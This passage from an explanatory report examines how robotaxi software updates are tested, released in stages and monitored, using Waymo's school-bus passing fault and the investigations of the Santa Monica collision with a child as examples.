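The test has to include the moment when the new behaviour appears. In the August fault, the robotaxi had often stopped before it started moving again. In those cases, a simulated test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a pass. Waymo has not published which school bus tests it ran on that version, so the public record doesn't show whether it had no suitable test or had one that missed the fault.

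Rare faults are also hard to catch with a small set of tests. If the fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses a week and wrongly passes two or three of them, the failure rate is about 1 in 2,000. A software version with that rate would handle 200 randomly chosen encounters without a mistake about nine times in ten. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 6,000 encounters without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 2,000.

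After a failure, engineers normally add it to the tests so that no later version can repeat it unnoticed. Passing that test shows that the software can handle the known example, but engineers need to test variations to learn whether they have fixed the whole class of failures. For a stopped school bus, ten bus models, five light patterns, four directions of approach and five lengths of wait make 1,000 combinations, before adding other cars that drive past illegally or a remote agent who gives the wrong answer.

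Waymo worked with Austin's school district to record different light patterns and conditions, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Those recordings should help the cars recognise a bus's signals, but they would help less with the August fault, because in those cases the car was already yielding to the bus and then stopped yielding.

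An update can also fix one problem while creating another, and not only at Waymo. Uber added a one-second braking delay to deal with false alarms, which left the car almost no time to brake in Tempe. Tesla may provide a more recent comparison. The Los Angeles Times reported that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, but it is too early to tell how well any repair works.

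### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, the developer installs new software in a small part of the fleet, watches for problems and then widens its use. If the software has a fault, it affects fewer cars than it would if the whole fleet were updated at once.

A small group of cars with new software may not encounter a rare problem. Suppose a fault would cause 2.5 illegal passes a week across the whole fleet. If 5 per cent of the cars have the new software, they will cause about one every eight weeks, and there is a 61 per cent chance that they will cause none in the first four. The August software took about four weeks to go from release to wide use, and the first known incident came a week or so later. The filing does not include the number of cars that had the software during those four weeks.

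Releasing an update in stages also has a drawback when the update is a repair, because the unrepaired cars keep driving. Waymo took 12 days to install the November update. A faster release would have removed the known fault sooner but left less time to notice any new fault the update introduced.

The developer can avoid that choice by restricting the service until the repair is ready. Waymo did this on freeways but not for the school bus problem, although Austin's school district asked it to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. According to the district, Waymo refused. The restriction would have lost Waymo much of its weekday business, but it would have protected students from every cause of illegal passing, including those Waymo had not yet found.

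Once an update is in use, monitoring has to cover more than crashes, because Waymo reported no collisions from either the school bus fault or the freeway closures. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case of the school bus fault. Outsiders found others because Austin's buses have cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm, but freeway construction sites may have nothing comparable.

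Reports from the public can help identify failures, but they don't give a failure rate. A June 2026 CNN analysis, described by Scripps News, found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis, including running red lights and driving into oncoming traffic. Waymo, which provides more than half a million trips a week, called the problems largely isolated. A few hundred incidents are rare among millions of trips, but several may still share a cause that engineers could repair.

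### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl who suddenly crossed its path near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of the last of five queuing cars, moved towards its front and crossed the road quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The robotaxi was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

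The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The preliminary report does not give the speed at impact. Waymo said the car had slowed significantly before hitting her, and presented this as evidence of the system's safety benefit.

The car's speed before braking also matters, and at such short range even a small difference can have a large effect. Suppose a child appears 5 metres ahead of a car that responds in a quarter of a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 17 mph, the car covers 1.9 metres before it starts braking and hits the child at about 8.5 mph. At 15 mph, it stops about 10 centimetres short of the child. The distance and response time are invented, so the example does not show that a slower robotaxi would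 have avoided this collision.

According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency is investigating whether the robotaxi was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. It is also examining whether Waymo's cars obey posted speed limits near schools, and what Waymo did after the impact. Comparing the robotaxi with a reference driver who starts at the same speed could show whether it braked well, but not whether it should have approached more slowly.

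NHTSA opened its inquiry on 28 January, and the NTSB is conducting its own. Neither had announced a conclusion when Reuters listed the inquiries into Waymo in November 2026. The girl's movement explains why the emergency began, but the investigators have not said whether a more cautious approach would have prevented the collision.
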